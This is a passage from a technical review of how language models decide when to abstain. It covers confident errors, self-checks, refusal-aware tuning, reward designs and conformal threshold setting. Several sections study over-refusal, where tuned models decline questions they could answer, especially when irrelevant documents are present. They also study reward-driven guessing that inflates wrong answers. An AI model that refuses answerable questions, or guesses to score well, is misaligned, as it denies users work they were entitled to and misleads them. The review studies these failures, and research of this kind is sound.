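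If these rates held across the whole question set, selective risk would fall from 71% to 49%, but about 1,000 right answers would be lost. Subject-linked errors would make up 43% of the remaining errors, up from 16% of the original ones. This matches the view's prediction that training removes the easier errors and leaves a larger proportion of those that look like knowledge.

Training the model directly on subject-linked errors did not solve the problem. It then refused 33% of new subject-linked errors and 23.5% of unlinked ones. However, the training made only one pass over 2,000 examples and changed only small add-on matrices, so more examples or a different method might do better.

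### Planted correlations

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) deliberately created false associations. They generated 20,000 fictional people, each with attributes such as a birth city, a university and an employer, and trained small language models on descriptions of some of them. A person's surname determined an attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise the attribute was random.

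Several methods, including measures of output uncertainty and probes on internal states, could detect the models' errors at ρ = 0, but most failed at ρ = 0.9. As ρ rose, models trained to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people did so less often, and they recalled less about the people they had learned about. Increasing the model size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters didn't help.

This experiment shows that a strong correlation suppresses refusals, but refusing would not always have been right. If unfamiliar people follow the same surname rule, a guess based on the surname is right at least 90% of the time at ρ = 0.9. Guessing is then the correct decision under Chow's rule with t = 0.75, and the wrong guesses are bad luck. Guessing becomes a bad decision when a pattern in the training text doesn't hold for the questions people ask.

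A model can't simply avoid learning such patterns, because it also needs them to answer new questions. Using a simplified mathematical model of learning, Wang and colleagues proved that a learner that generalized well had to pick up the correlation, which made it overconfident about unfamiliar cases. A learner that only memorized its examples could easily recognize unfamiliar cases but could barely generalize.

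They looked for the same effect in GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller open models, using SimpleQA questions. They estimated association strength by how often the names in a question and in the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. When this overlap was greater, the models' stated confidence was higher and ten repeated answers agreed more often. Some of that rise may be justified, since correct answers probably also share articles with their questions. The stronger evidence is that most detection methods did little better than chance for GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B in the group with the highest overlap.

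### Errors above 95% confidence

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted models' errors by confidence level. They compared five base models with versions that had gone through post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Each model answered about 22,000 factual questions, and its confidence in an answer was the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's words.

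Post-training increased the number of errors made with at least 0.95 confidence by a factor of 10 to 35. This ratio exaggerates the change because post-trained models were more confident in general. The number of correct answers from Mistral-7B in this confidence range also rose, from 2,378 to 4,133. Selective risk in this range, calculated from the published counts, is a better comparison.

| Model | Base: risk above 0.95 | Post-trained: risk above 0.95 | Post-trained: share of all errors above 0.95 |
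|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4% | 25% | 11% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3% | 26% | 13% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 3% | 11% | 5% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 3% | 11% | 5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4% | 23% | 16% |

An operator who treated Mistral's scores as probabilities and set t = 0.95 would lose an average of 0.20 per released answer. That is about 0.05 per question asked, ten times the total loss in the noisy-confidence example. However, confident errors were a minority, since between 84% and 95% of the post-trained models' errors had confidence below 0.95 (last column). They matter because a high threshold lets through only the confident errors.

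Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to changes in the models' weights and less to the chat format. The evidence is mixed. When they prompted three post-trained models without the chat format, confident errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the base models. But removing the format also eliminated about half of the increase for Mistral, two thirds for Qwen3-8B and more than four fifths for an earlier LLaMA model.

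It is also unclear which subjects produce confident errors. Huang and colleagues found them most often for obscure and moderately known subjects, but Cheang and colleagues found subject-linked errors mainly for popular ones. Huang and colleagues defined their errors by a high probability and Cheang and colleagues by dependence on a name, so they may have studied different failures.

Results for larger recent models rely on self-reported confidence. *FirmCORe* (2026), a benchmark on possible collaborations between companies, had models label their confidence in each answer. Under strict scoring, which required all four parts of an answer to match, 34.6% of the answers labelled "High" were wrong for Qwen3.6-Max and 39.6% for Qwen3.7-Plus. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B labelled 90% of its answers in Chinese "High", so abstaining on the rest could remove few errors.

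### Agreement between samples

A common way to detect errors is to ask a model the same question several times. If it is guessing, its answers should vary. Semantic entropy measures this variation by grouping answers with the same meaning and calculating how widely the answers are spread across the groups. It is zero when all the answers have the same meaning, even if they are wrong.

In Huang and colleagues' tests, the post-trained models repeated the same false answer on resampling for 68.4% of their confident errors. *Code-MUE* (2026) describes a DeepSeek coding model asked to write a function that returns the even digits between two numbers. Its solutions agreed almost completely (an entropy of 0.0485), and all of them were wrong.

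In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested how confident errors affect an abstention threshold, using four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on general and medical questions. Qwen3-4B gave a large number of answers with semantic entropy close to zero, and many of them were wrong. When Ministral-8B answered biomedical questions, no threshold on an entropy-based score could bring selective risk below 15% at a useful level of coverage.

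A score can have this problem and still have a high AUROC. Suppose a model gives 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones. Sixty of the right answers and six of the wrong ones have zero entropy, and the score ranks the other 34 perfectly. Its AUROC is 0.89, but no threshold can bring selective risk below 7.9%, so a system with a 5% target would have to abstain on everything. AUROC counts all pairs of right and wrong answers equally, whereas meeting a strict target depends almost entirely on the answers ranked highest.

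Phillips and colleagues found AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.88 for semantic entropy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Huang and colleagues reported 0.51 for post-trained models, but they had resampled questions that produced confident errors. Entropy is probably worse at separating right answers from wrong ones among answers selected for high confidence than among all answers, so 0.51 shouldn't be taken as its general performance.

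### Asking a model to check its answers

Asking a model to judge its own answer might catch errors that resampling misses. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, had models answer multiple-choice questions and then judge whether each answer was true or false. The confidence score was the probability of "True". The table shows the coverage Qwen2.5-7B could reach with at most 10% of its answers wrong. ARC-Challenge consists of hard science questions, and TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions.

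| Confidence score | ARC-Challenge | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability per token | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Self-verification | 46.3% | 0.3% |
| Total log-probability | 33.4% | 11.8% |

The improvement on ARC-Challenge is large partly because the starting point, average log-probability, had an AUROC of 0.555, hardly better than chance. The total log-probability reached 33.4% coverage without a second pass. On TruthfulQA, self-verification made no useful difference at this error rate, although it raised AUROC from 0.593 to 0.667.

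The contrast fits the view. A model may notice on a second look that its reasoning was weak, but if it has learned a misconception, its check can rely on the same one. Phalod offers this only as an interpretation, since the two sets of questions differ in many other ways. Results also varied between models. On TruthfulQA, self-verification reduced TinyLlama's AUROC from 0.562 to 0.363, so the model tended to rate wrong answers above right ones.

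Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, report such an inversion for self-reported confidence in four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, with AUROC between 0.28 and 0.36. Half of their 200 questions had known answers, including odd facts such as the cube shape of wombat droppings. The other half were unanswerable because they were about invented people, papers and events, or about things nobody could know. The models were most confident about plausible inventions.

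The only confidence prompt in the paper is "How confident are you in this answer?" The paper gives no scale for the replies and no separate results for the four models. It judges signals by whether they separate answerable from unanswerable questions, so a confident, correct reply that a treaty never existed would count against the model's self-report. If the confidence ranking were consistently inverted, it would still be useful, because an operator could reverse it and turn an AUROC of 0.3 into 0.7.

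Mason and Anand also prove that a supervisor who sees only text and lacks the resources to check it cannot teach a model to distinguish real knowledge from plausible invention. The theorem assumes that the two look identical to the supervisor. It explains why text might carry no information about correctness, but it doesn't predict that a model will be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

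Other studies found that self-reported confidence was uninformative or only weakly useful. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of Apple's on-device model, found an average stated confidence of about 99% and AUROCs of 0.529 and 0.519 on its two tasks. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026), which tested questions that depend on a definition the model hasn't seen, found AUROCs between 0.636 and 0.660. These results don't support a general rule that models are most confident when they are wrong.

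Confidence also depends on how the question is asked. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open models the same answers, either as the model's own or as the user's. Confidence averaged 16 to 27 percentage points higher for the model's own answers, depending on how the models expressed it. Presenting an answer as the user's improved calibration. This may correct a misplaced abstention threshold, but if confidence falls equally for right and wrong answers, their ranking doesn't change and the confident errors stay at the top.

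### Information that self-assessment cannot use

A model's self-report might be poor even though the model contains better information about its errors. Agolli distinguishes three kinds of information in a system: what an outsider could recover from its internal states, what affects which conclusions it keeps, and what is available when it assesses itself. In one study Agolli cites, a probe on a model's internal states detected errors with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.74 when the model judged its own answers.

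Agolli uses this distinction to discuss epistemic akrasia, which means believing something while believing that one's evidence doesn't justify it. It seems obvious that a self-correcting agent in this state should give up the belief. The best argument for this is practical. If the agent can't tell good warnings from misleading ones, and most are good, obeying all of them works better than ignoring all of them.

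The argument fails if something else in the agent can distinguish well-reasoned conclusions from badly reasoned ones. Agolli imagines 1,000 conclusions that a reliable evaluator has warned against, of which 900 rest on bad reasoning and 100 on good reasoning. Keeping a well-reasoned conclusion earns one point, and keeping a badly reasoned one loses a point. Dropping them all scores 0, and keeping them all scores −800. But the agent might also have an internal signal, unavailable to its self-assessment, that is present for 95% of the well-reasoned conclusions and 5% of the others. Keeping only the conclusions with that signal would retain 95 well-reasoned ones and 45 badly reasoned ones, for a score of 50.

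The self-assessment in this example uses a different clue and is right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions. Yet it rejects 101 of the 140 that the agent keeps, and 57 of those 101 are well reasoned. Letting it overrule the agent would reduce the score to 37. A veto changes the result only where the two disagree, and here those cases include most of the self-assessment's mistakes. The self-assessment can still help decide what to check, because 44 of the 101 conclusions it rejects are bad, compared with 1 of the 39 it approves.

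In selective prediction, a score can be accurate overall but inaccurate in the cases where it decides the outcome. In Agolli's example, a self-assessment rejects good conclusions. A confident error is the reverse, where the self-assessment approves a bad answer even though other information in the model may point against it. Agolli accepts that no current system is known to fit the full description.

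*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) partly supports this view. Four open models solved mathematical reasoning problems and stated their confidence at each step. At their first error, their stated confidence averaged between 95.1% and 99.9%. When the experimenters inserted a statement of 10% confidence at that step, the models corrected the error 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points more often than after a statement of 95%. The models could respond to doubt but rarely expressed it themselves. This doesn't show that they contained unused information about where the error was, because inserting the same doubt at correct steps made them abandon valid reasoning and reduced the share of problems solved by up to 22.8 points.

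### What better scores recover

The main reply to this view is that a confident error under one score may not be confident under another. Phillips and colleagues trained a probe to predict from a model's internal states whether its answer would be correct. Among answers with zero semantic entropy, the probe often gave the wrong ones higher risk scores. Combining the probe with entropy generally improved the risk-coverage curve and brought the actual error rate closer to the target. The clearest exception was semantic entropy on the hardest medical questions, where the error rate did not reliably move closer to the target.

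However, probes recover only part of the loss. Cheang and colleagues' best probe reached 0.69 on subject-linked errors in LLaMA and 0.63 in Mistral, better than the answer's probability but far below the results for unlinked errors. When they trained probes on both kinds of error together, performance on unlinked errors fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8. These were simple probes on two small models, so a better method might extract more.

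Another approach is to compare answers from different models, which may not have learned the same false associations. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that when one model's samples agreed closely, other models disagreed more with its wrong answers than with its right ones. Comparing models can't catch a misconception that they all share. In the audit of Apple's model, a self-check improved AUROC over the best low-compute signal by 0.194 on factual questions and 0.108 on reasoning, so even the same model can sometimes provide a better score.

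Detecting some confident errors requires information from outside the model. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* found that stated confidence flagged errors well once the model had the missing definition, although the definition also changed which questions it got wrong. Mason and Anand found that output entropy was misleading for citations, because models produced invented references more confidently than real ones. A lookup that checks whether the cited source exists doesn't depend on the model's confidence. When they combined this lookup with entropy and had the resources to verify 30% of the answers, accuracy rose from 90.2% to 91.8% on a set where one question in eight involved an invented citation.

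## The view that abstention can be taught by training

On this view, models may abstain badly because ordinary training rewards guessing, so they never learn which answers to withhold. They could learn this if developers trained them on different targets.

### The incentive to guess

A leaderboard that counts only right answers never scores an abstention above a guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks score models this way, and that developers who optimize for benchmarks therefore train models to guess.

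Reinforcement learning usually samples a group of responses to the same question, scores them, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If only right answers earn a reward, an abstention scores the same as a wrong answer. Its score equals the average if the group contains no right answer and falls below it otherwise, so the reward can make abstention rarer but never more common.

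In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B with such a reward and tested it on four sets of factual questions. Without documents to consult, the model abstained on 15% of the questions before training and on none afterwards. Right answers rose from 32.1% to 36.7% and wrong answers from 53.1% to 63.3%, so the model would have scored higher on a leaderboard based on plain accuracy.

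In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of reward with the scoring behind Chow's rule, using three models and two sets of questions. At thresholds of 0.6 and 0.8, the models trained with an error penalty scored 0.13 to 0.45 higher per question. But in five of the six cases their score was still slightly below zero, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. The penalty stopped most of the bad guessing but did not teach the models which questions were worth answering.

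### Refusal-aware tuning

The best-known supervised method comes from Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*. It has four steps:

1. Ask the model each training question once.
2. Split the questions by whether its answer was right.
3. Add an expression of uncertainty to the target for each question it got wrong.
4. Fine-tune the model on both sets.

In the main version, every target contains the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" or "I am unsure". In a variant, a phrase such as "It is impossible to know" replaces the answer to each question the model got wrong. The later studies below use this variant.

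One test used LLaMA-13B and ParaRel, a set of simple facts about people, places and organisations. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model got 66.5% of the questions right and the rest wrong. After training with the replacement variant, it answered only 44% of the questions but got 87% of those right. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell by 27.8 percentage points and right answers by 28.2. Under Chow's scoring, the variant is better than ordinary fine-tuning only if t is above about 0.5. The trade-off was better for kinds of fact absent from the training data, where wrong answers fell by 51 points and right answers by 19.

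Zhang, Diao and colleagues concluded that refusing is a skill that carries over to new tasks. As further evidence, they reported that a model trained with the main version of their method refused 96% of questions with false premises, such as why mice can catch cats, compared with 6% after ordinary fine-tuning. But that test contained only questions that should be refused, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%.

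### Opposite labels for similar questions

Refusal-aware tuning often makes a model abstain on questions it used to get right. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, cite a case where accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 45.1% to 28.6%. They blame how the method labels its training questions. The method measures the model's accuracy on each question, for example as the share of ten sampled answers that are right. If the accuracy is below a threshold τ, the training target becomes "I don't know"; otherwise it stays the same.

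Suppose a model tries two questions about equally obscure singers 50 times each. It gets one right 24 times and the other 26 times, so its measured accuracies are 0.48 and 0.52. A cutoff of 0.5 would label the first question "I don't know" and let the second keep its answer. The difference could easily be due to chance. If the model's true accuracy were exactly 0.5 on both questions, they would fall on opposite sides of the cutoff about half the time.

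If the model's internal representations of the two questions are almost the same, it has to give both about the same probability of abstention, q. Fine-tuning then minimizes

−log q − log(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = 0.5. But Zhu and colleagues trained on four "I don't know" examples for every answered one. If questions near the cut appear in that ratio, the first term counts four times and the minimum moves to q = 0.8. A model that always chooses its most probable output would then abstain on both questions.

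At t = 0.5 this mistake would be almost harmless, because abstaining at p = 0.52 loses only 0.02. But questions with similar representations can have very different accuracies. A model may be equally unsure where two singers were born, and its usual guess may be right for one and wrong for the other. If the measured accuracies are 0.9 and 0.1, the labels conflict in the same way, but abstaining on both questions loses 0.4 on the first.

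Zhu and colleagues measure such conflicts with a conflict rate. For each question labelled "I don't know", they find the most similar question that kept its answer, using the cosine similarity between the model's representations of the two. The conflict rate is

number of "I don't know" questions whose closest match exceeds 0.97 / number of "I don't know" questions.

They found substantial rates across several models and datasets. The measure doesn't account for the gap between the two accuracies, so it can't separate harmless conflicts near the cutoff from serious ones. It also tends to rise as more questions keep their answers, because each has more possible matches.

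### Labels that go out of date

Another conflict is that fine-tuning changes which questions the model can answer. A question may be labelled "I don't know" at the start even though the model would get it right halfway through training. Zhu and colleagues tested for this by briefly fine-tuning the model on questions it already answered well, then measuring its accuracy again. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, accuracy rose for 69% of the questions that had started below 0.5. On TriviaQA, it rose for between 12% and 23% of them, depending on the amount of training.

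Accuracy on MMLU meant the probability the model gave to the right option. Any increase counted, even from 0.10 to 0.12, so many of these questions may have stayed below the cutoff. Accuracy rose for only about 13% of the questions that started above 0.5, so part of the change may be a general flattening of the model's probabilities, which raises low values and lowers high ones.

Their remedy, CRaFT, discards questions below the cut whose accuracy rose in the trial run. It then ranks the remaining questions by certainty, which depends on how concentrated the model's answers are, right or wrong. It keeps the most certain questions above the cut and the least certain below it. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B as percentages of all questions.

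| Method | MMLU: right | MMLU: wrong | TriviaQA: right | TriviaQA: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.8 | 33.1 | 66.8 | 33.2 |
| Prompt that permits "I don't know" | 50.0 | 17.0 | 53.9 | 20.8 |
| Tuning with a hard cut | 63.9 | 21.6 | 45.4 | 13.2 |
| CRaFT | 53.3 | 9.6 | 43.5 | 10.9 |

CRaFT was meant to reduce over-refusal, but it gave fewer right answers than the hard cut on both tests. It was better overall only because it also gave fewer wrong answers. On TriviaQA at t = 0.5, neither kind of tuning beat answering every question, because each removed slightly more right answers than wrong ones.

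Zhu and colleagues report larger gains because their own measure penalizes errors more heavily. It equals the share of right answers minus a multiple of the share of wrong ones, and the multiple is the original model's ratio of right to wrong answers. This is Chow's scoring, up to scale, with t set to the original model's accuracy. For Llama-3-8B, the implied threshold is 0.67 on MMLU and 0.40 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Always abstaining scores 0. On Natural Questions, which the training hadn't covered, CRaFT scored 0.4 and the simple prompt scored 5.0.

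Of the questions a model gets wrong, CRaFT trains it to abstain on those it is least certain about, so confident errors are the first to be left out of the training data. Cheang and colleagues' test suggests that learning to refuse on other errors would not teach the model to refuse on many of these confident ones.

### A reward for abstaining

Reinforcement learning avoids fixed labels, because the reward depends on the model's current responses. Wei and colleagues' method, TruthRL, gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. This sets a threshold of 0.5, because if p is the probability that the answer is right, the expected reward for answering is 2p − 1, which is above zero only when p is above 0.5.

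The same threshold appears when responses are compared within a group. If a group of G responses contains R right answers and W wrong ones, its average reward is (R − W)/G. An abstention has a reward of 0, which is above this average when wrong answers outnumber right ones. Training then makes abstention more likely on that question.

For Llama-3.1-8B without documents, TruthRL cut wrong answers from 53.1% to 20.5% of questions, while right answers fell only from 32.1% to 31.0%. With retrieved documents, wrong answers fell from 54.1% to 18.8% and right answers rose from 37.7% to 44.4%, so part of the improvement came from better answering. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, the trained model still gave more wrong answers than right ones in both settings, so even at its own threshold of 0.5 it would have done better by always abstaining.

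Refusal-aware tuning did much worse in the same comparison, with 33.5% wrong and 19.9% right without documents. But Wei and colleagues labelled a question "I don't know" only if all 256 sampled answers were wrong. A question that the model had a 0.01 chance of getting right would usually have kept its answer, so their version taught the model to answer even when its chance of being right was far below a threshold of 0.5.

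TruthRL also fails to change the model when every sampled response to a question is the same wrong answer, because every reward is then −1 and none is above average. Such repetition was common among the confident errors that Huang and colleagues resampled. The reward can discourage these errors directly only if the model sometimes abstains on the same questions.

### How the threshold cancels out

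One extension is to state a threshold t in the prompt and use Chow's scoring (1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one) as the reward, so that a single model learns to follow any threshold. Terven and colleagues point out a difficulty. If a group of responses contains no abstentions, raising t lowers all the rewards equally, and subtracting the group average removes the change.

Terven and colleagues compare each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers in its group. In a group of eight answers, three right and five wrong, a right answer earns 0.4 at a threshold of t = 0.6, and the other seven average 2/7 − 0.6. At t = 0.9, it earns 0.1, and the others average 2/7 − 0.9. The difference is 5/7 in both cases, so the model receives the same training signal at either threshold.

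Replacing one of the wrong answers with an abstention makes the threshold matter again. The abstention earns 0 and the other seven answers average 3/7 − t, so the abstention's advantage is t − 3/7, which is 0.17 at t = 0.6 and 0.47 at t = 0.9. The model can therefore learn about the threshold only from questions that it sometimes answers and sometimes abstains on.

TruthRL also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. When none of the responses is an abstention, this removes the effect of the penalty's size too. The training signal would be the same whether the penalty for a wrong answer was 1 or 9.

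Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on prompts with thresholds of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9. In one version the reward used the threshold in the prompt, and in a control it always used 0.75. Raising the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage on TriviaQA by 2.0 percentage points in the first version and 2.2 points in the control. If p, the probability that the model's answer is correct, were spread evenly between 0 and 1, coverage should have fallen by 20 points. The small drop seems to come from the wording of the prompt, since the control showed it too.

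Training did improve the average score, from −0.141 for the original model to between −0.027 and 0.009. The runs were small, with 504 training questions and three random seeds, and the results varied a lot between seeds. The automatic grading was also strict. In a sample of 150 responses, it marked 40 as wrong that a reviewer judged correct. The same kind of check determined the rewards, so training probably penalized some right answers. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that reinforcement learning can teach a model to follow a threshold.

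### Answer rates that ignore the reward

If the threshold signal is this weak, changing the reward should have little effect on how often a trained model answers. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Che and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues found this in 2026, when answer rates under different rewards fell within a narrow, cautious range.

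Zhang, Wang and colleagues also observed this when they trained three models with TruthRL on three sets of factual questions, changing only the reward for abstaining. If abstaining earns a, answering is better when its expected reward, 2p − 1, is above a, so the threshold for p is (1 + a)/2. The table shows averages over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Coverage | Selective risk |
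|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 55.4% | 28.1% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 55.8% | 26.9% |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 55.4% | 27.3% |

Average coverage hardly changed, although the threshold tripled between the last row and the first. In one case coverage moved in the wrong direction. On PopQA, a set of questions about things of varying popularity, Llama-3.1-8B answered 38% of the questions when abstaining lost it half a point and 46% when abstaining earned it half a point. At a threshold of 0.75, selective risk was above 25% in six of the nine combinations, so always abstaining would have earned a higher reward in those six.

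The models responded to difficulty, with coverage ranging from about 19% on PopQA to 92% on TriviaQA, but not to the penalty for an error. One likely reason is that a group of only abstentions provides as little training signal as a group of only answers, because every reward is the same. Once a model always abstains on a question, nothing in the reward leads it to try answering again. According to Zhang, Wang and colleagues, Che and colleagues attribute the collapse to this loss of signal and to a similar loss in the part of the training objective that keeps the model close to its starting point.

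Another possible reason is that the threshold may matter for only a few questions. If a model gets most training questions either almost always right or almost always wrong, all three rewards favor the same choice between answering and abstaining on those questions. Coverage would then stay much the same even if training worked as intended. This could explain why the three rewards gave such similar results, but not why more than a quarter of the released answers were wrong.

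Two methods, UCPO (from Zeng and colleagues) and TIAR, are meant to prevent the collapse by adjusting the credit for abstaining during training. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained the same three models with UCPO, the models had lower average coverage (41%) and higher average selective risk (32%) than with TruthRL. They did not test TIAR, but they doubt that such adjustments can fully solve the problem if Che and colleagues are right about its cause.

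### Training the ranking

In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a model to state a confidence score with each answer and reward it for giving right answers higher scores than wrong ones. The operator chooses a threshold afterwards, so the reward contains no threshold that could cancel out.

Their method, RLSR, aims to reduce the area under the risk-coverage curve. With N answers, a wrong answer ranked r-th from the least confident adds 1/N times the following weight to that area:

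1/N + 1/(N − 1) + … + 1/(N − r + 1).

In the ten-question example, answer C was wrong but ranked third, so its weight is 1.43 and it contributes 0.143 of the total area of 0.222. Answer J was also wrong but ranked last, so it contributes only 0.01.

RLSR ranks 1,536 responses at a time by confidence, 32 for each of 48 questions. Each response has a weight, which is its reward if the answer is right and its penalty if the answer is wrong. The weight is nearly zero for the least confident response, about 0.7 in the middle of the ranking and 7.9 for the most confident, so confident errors are penalized most heavily. The model can also learn from a question it always gets wrong, because it is penalized less when it is less confident in the wrong answer.

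Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotPotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. The area fell from 0.60 to 0.44, compared with 0.56 for a reward based only on correct answers and 0.51 for one that also rewarded calibration. Accuracy on the 10% of answers with the highest confidence rose from 46% to 66%. After training on mathematics, the gain over the calibration reward was much smaller (0.24 compared with 0.26).

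To check whether the improvement came only from better answers, the researchers compared the models' confidence on questions that all three trained models got right with their confidence on questions that all three got wrong. The model trained with RLSR stated an average confidence of 0.89 when right and 0.52 when wrong. The model rewarded only for right answers stated 1.00 and 0.98. This is good evidence that training can improve how well a model ranks its own answers, at least on questions like those it trained on.

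The new scores were less well calibrated than those from the calibration reward, so an operator can't treat them as probabilities. Good ranking also didn't guarantee useful coverage at a strict target. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Luo and colleagues looked for a threshold that would give 75% accuracy. The model trained on HotPotQA met the target only at the highest confidence, 1.0, where it answered 3.0% of the test questions and got 78.9% of those right (30 of 38). That sample is too small to be sure that the model's true accuracy at that threshold is above 75%.

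### Abstention with retrieved documents

Many systems search for documents and add them to the prompt before the model answers. This changes p, the model's chance of answering correctly, because a useful document can supply a missing fact and irrelevant ones can distract the model. A model that has learned to abstain by recognizing questions it couldn't answer from memory may therefore abstain on the wrong questions.

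Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, tested this with Qwen2.5-7B. They identified the questions that the model could usually answer from memory, then measured how often it refused them. Without documents, the original model refused none of these questions, and a version given refusal-aware tuning refused 10.5%. With ten irrelevant documents in the prompt, the original model refused 35.5% and the tuned version refused 67.8%.

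Including irrelevant documents in the training prompts taught the model to answer from memory when it could and to abstain otherwise. With ten irrelevant documents, its over-refusal rate fell to 27.0%, and the share of all questions that it either answered correctly or properly refused rose from 29.0% to 62.0%.

The benefit disappeared when one of the ten documents contained the answer. The original model then handled 86.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 83.0% after refusal-aware tuning and 78.7% after training with irrelevant documents. The model trained with irrelevant documents still refused 23% of all questions. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to refusal training, which teaches a model to abstain on questions it can't answer from memory, even when the prompt contains the answer.

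## The view that the threshold should be set and certified from outside

The training methods in the last section try to teach the model the threshold, yet coverage hardly changed when researchers varied the reward for abstaining. On another view, the model only has to supply a score that ranks its answers. Someone else can then use labelled questions to set the threshold and prove a limit on the error rate.

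This approach has advantages over training a model to abstain. The score doesn't have to be a calibrated probability, because the operator uses the labelled questions to find where in the ranking to set the threshold. The operator doesn't need access to the model's weights and can change the target by recalculating the threshold, without retraining the model. The proof also holds wherever the errors fall in the ranking. Confident errors are still just as hard to separate from right answers, but they are counted as errors on the labelled questions, so the operator either abstains more or finds that no threshold meets the target.

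### Exchangeability and conformal risk control

The proof assumes exchangeability, which means that the labelled questions and the new question were equally likely to come in any order. Questions drawn independently from the same source satisfy this assumption.

Suppose an operator has n labelled questions and wants the system to answer at most a share α of all questions wrongly. If the operator also knew the correct answer to a new question, they could choose the lowest threshold at which the system answers at most α(n + 1) of the n + 1 questions wrongly. The new question is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so the chance that the system answers it wrongly is at most α.

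The operator doesn't know the new answer, so conformal risk control counts it as an error in advance. It picks the lowest threshold at which

(wrong answers on the calibration set + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

This threshold is at least as high as the one chosen with full knowledge, and raising a threshold can't increase the unconditional error rate, so the chance of a wrong answer is still at most α.

With 99 labelled questions and a 5% target, the system may answer at most four wrongly, because the calculation adds one extra question and counts it as an error. With fewer than 19 labelled questions, no threshold qualifies, because that assumed error alone is more than 5% of the total.

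The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new questions. An operator who happens to draw easy calibration questions will set the threshold too low, and their error rate can then exceed the target even though the average across draws meets it. A stronger guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ for the threshold the operator actually chose, but it needs a larger safety margin. With 1,000 labelled questions and a 5% target, the average guarantee requires a calibration error rate about 0.1 percentage points below the target. The stronger guarantee requires one 3.9 points below at δ = 0.05 if it uses a simple confidence bound (Hoeffding's inequality), although tighter bounds reduce this.

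### Conformal abstention

The first application of this method to abstention by language models came from Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Have the model give its most probable answer to a question, then sample ten more answers with some randomness.
2. Ask the same model how many of the ten mean the same as the first answer, given the question. This number is the confidence score.
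3. Do this for every question in the calibration set, and choose the lowest threshold that satisfies the rule above.
4. For a new question, release the first answer if its score reaches the threshold, and abstain otherwise.

One version of the score averages the possible counts from 0 to 10, weighting each by the probability the model gives it. The result can be a fraction, which allows a finer choice of threshold.

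The team tested the method with a Gemini Pro model of the time. One test used 4,000 questions from Temporal Sequences, which asks when a person could have visited a place, given a list of sightings elsewhere. With a 10% target and 3,200 calibration questions, the system abstained on 11.7% of the test questions and answered 8.2% wrongly. When the score was the log-probability of the whole answer, the error rate was similar (8.4%), but the system abstained almost twice as often (21.9%). The answers to these questions can be long, and an answer's total probability falls with its length whether or not it is right. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, the two scores did about equally well.

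As Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues acknowledge, this score misses errors that the model repeats in every sample, but the guarantee still covers them.

### Errors per question and errors per answer

The guarantee limits the unconditional error rate, not selective risk. If a system answers 20 of 100 questions and gets five of those wrong, its unconditional error rate is 5%, but its selective risk, the error rate among the answers a reader sees, is 25%.

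A system with useless scores can still meet a target for unconditional error by answering fewer questions. Suppose a model is wrong on 40% of questions and its scores are random. If it answers only one question in eight, its unconditional error rate falls to 5%, but 40% of the answers it releases are still wrong.

The gap was much smaller in the Temporal Sequences test because coverage was high. Dividing the error rates by coverage gives a selective risk of about 9.3% for the agreement score and 10.8% for the log-probability score, so only the second risk was above 10%.

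An unconditional limit suits an operator who cares about the total number of wrong answers, for example because each one leads to a complaint. But *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the error rate among the answers given is usually more relevant, because users can see whether a system has answered.

### Why selective risk is harder to guarantee

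Selective risk is a ratio, and raising the threshold can increase it, as the ten-question example showed. To avoid working with a ratio, one can rewrite the condition that selective risk is at most α as

wrong answers − α × all released answers ≤ 0.

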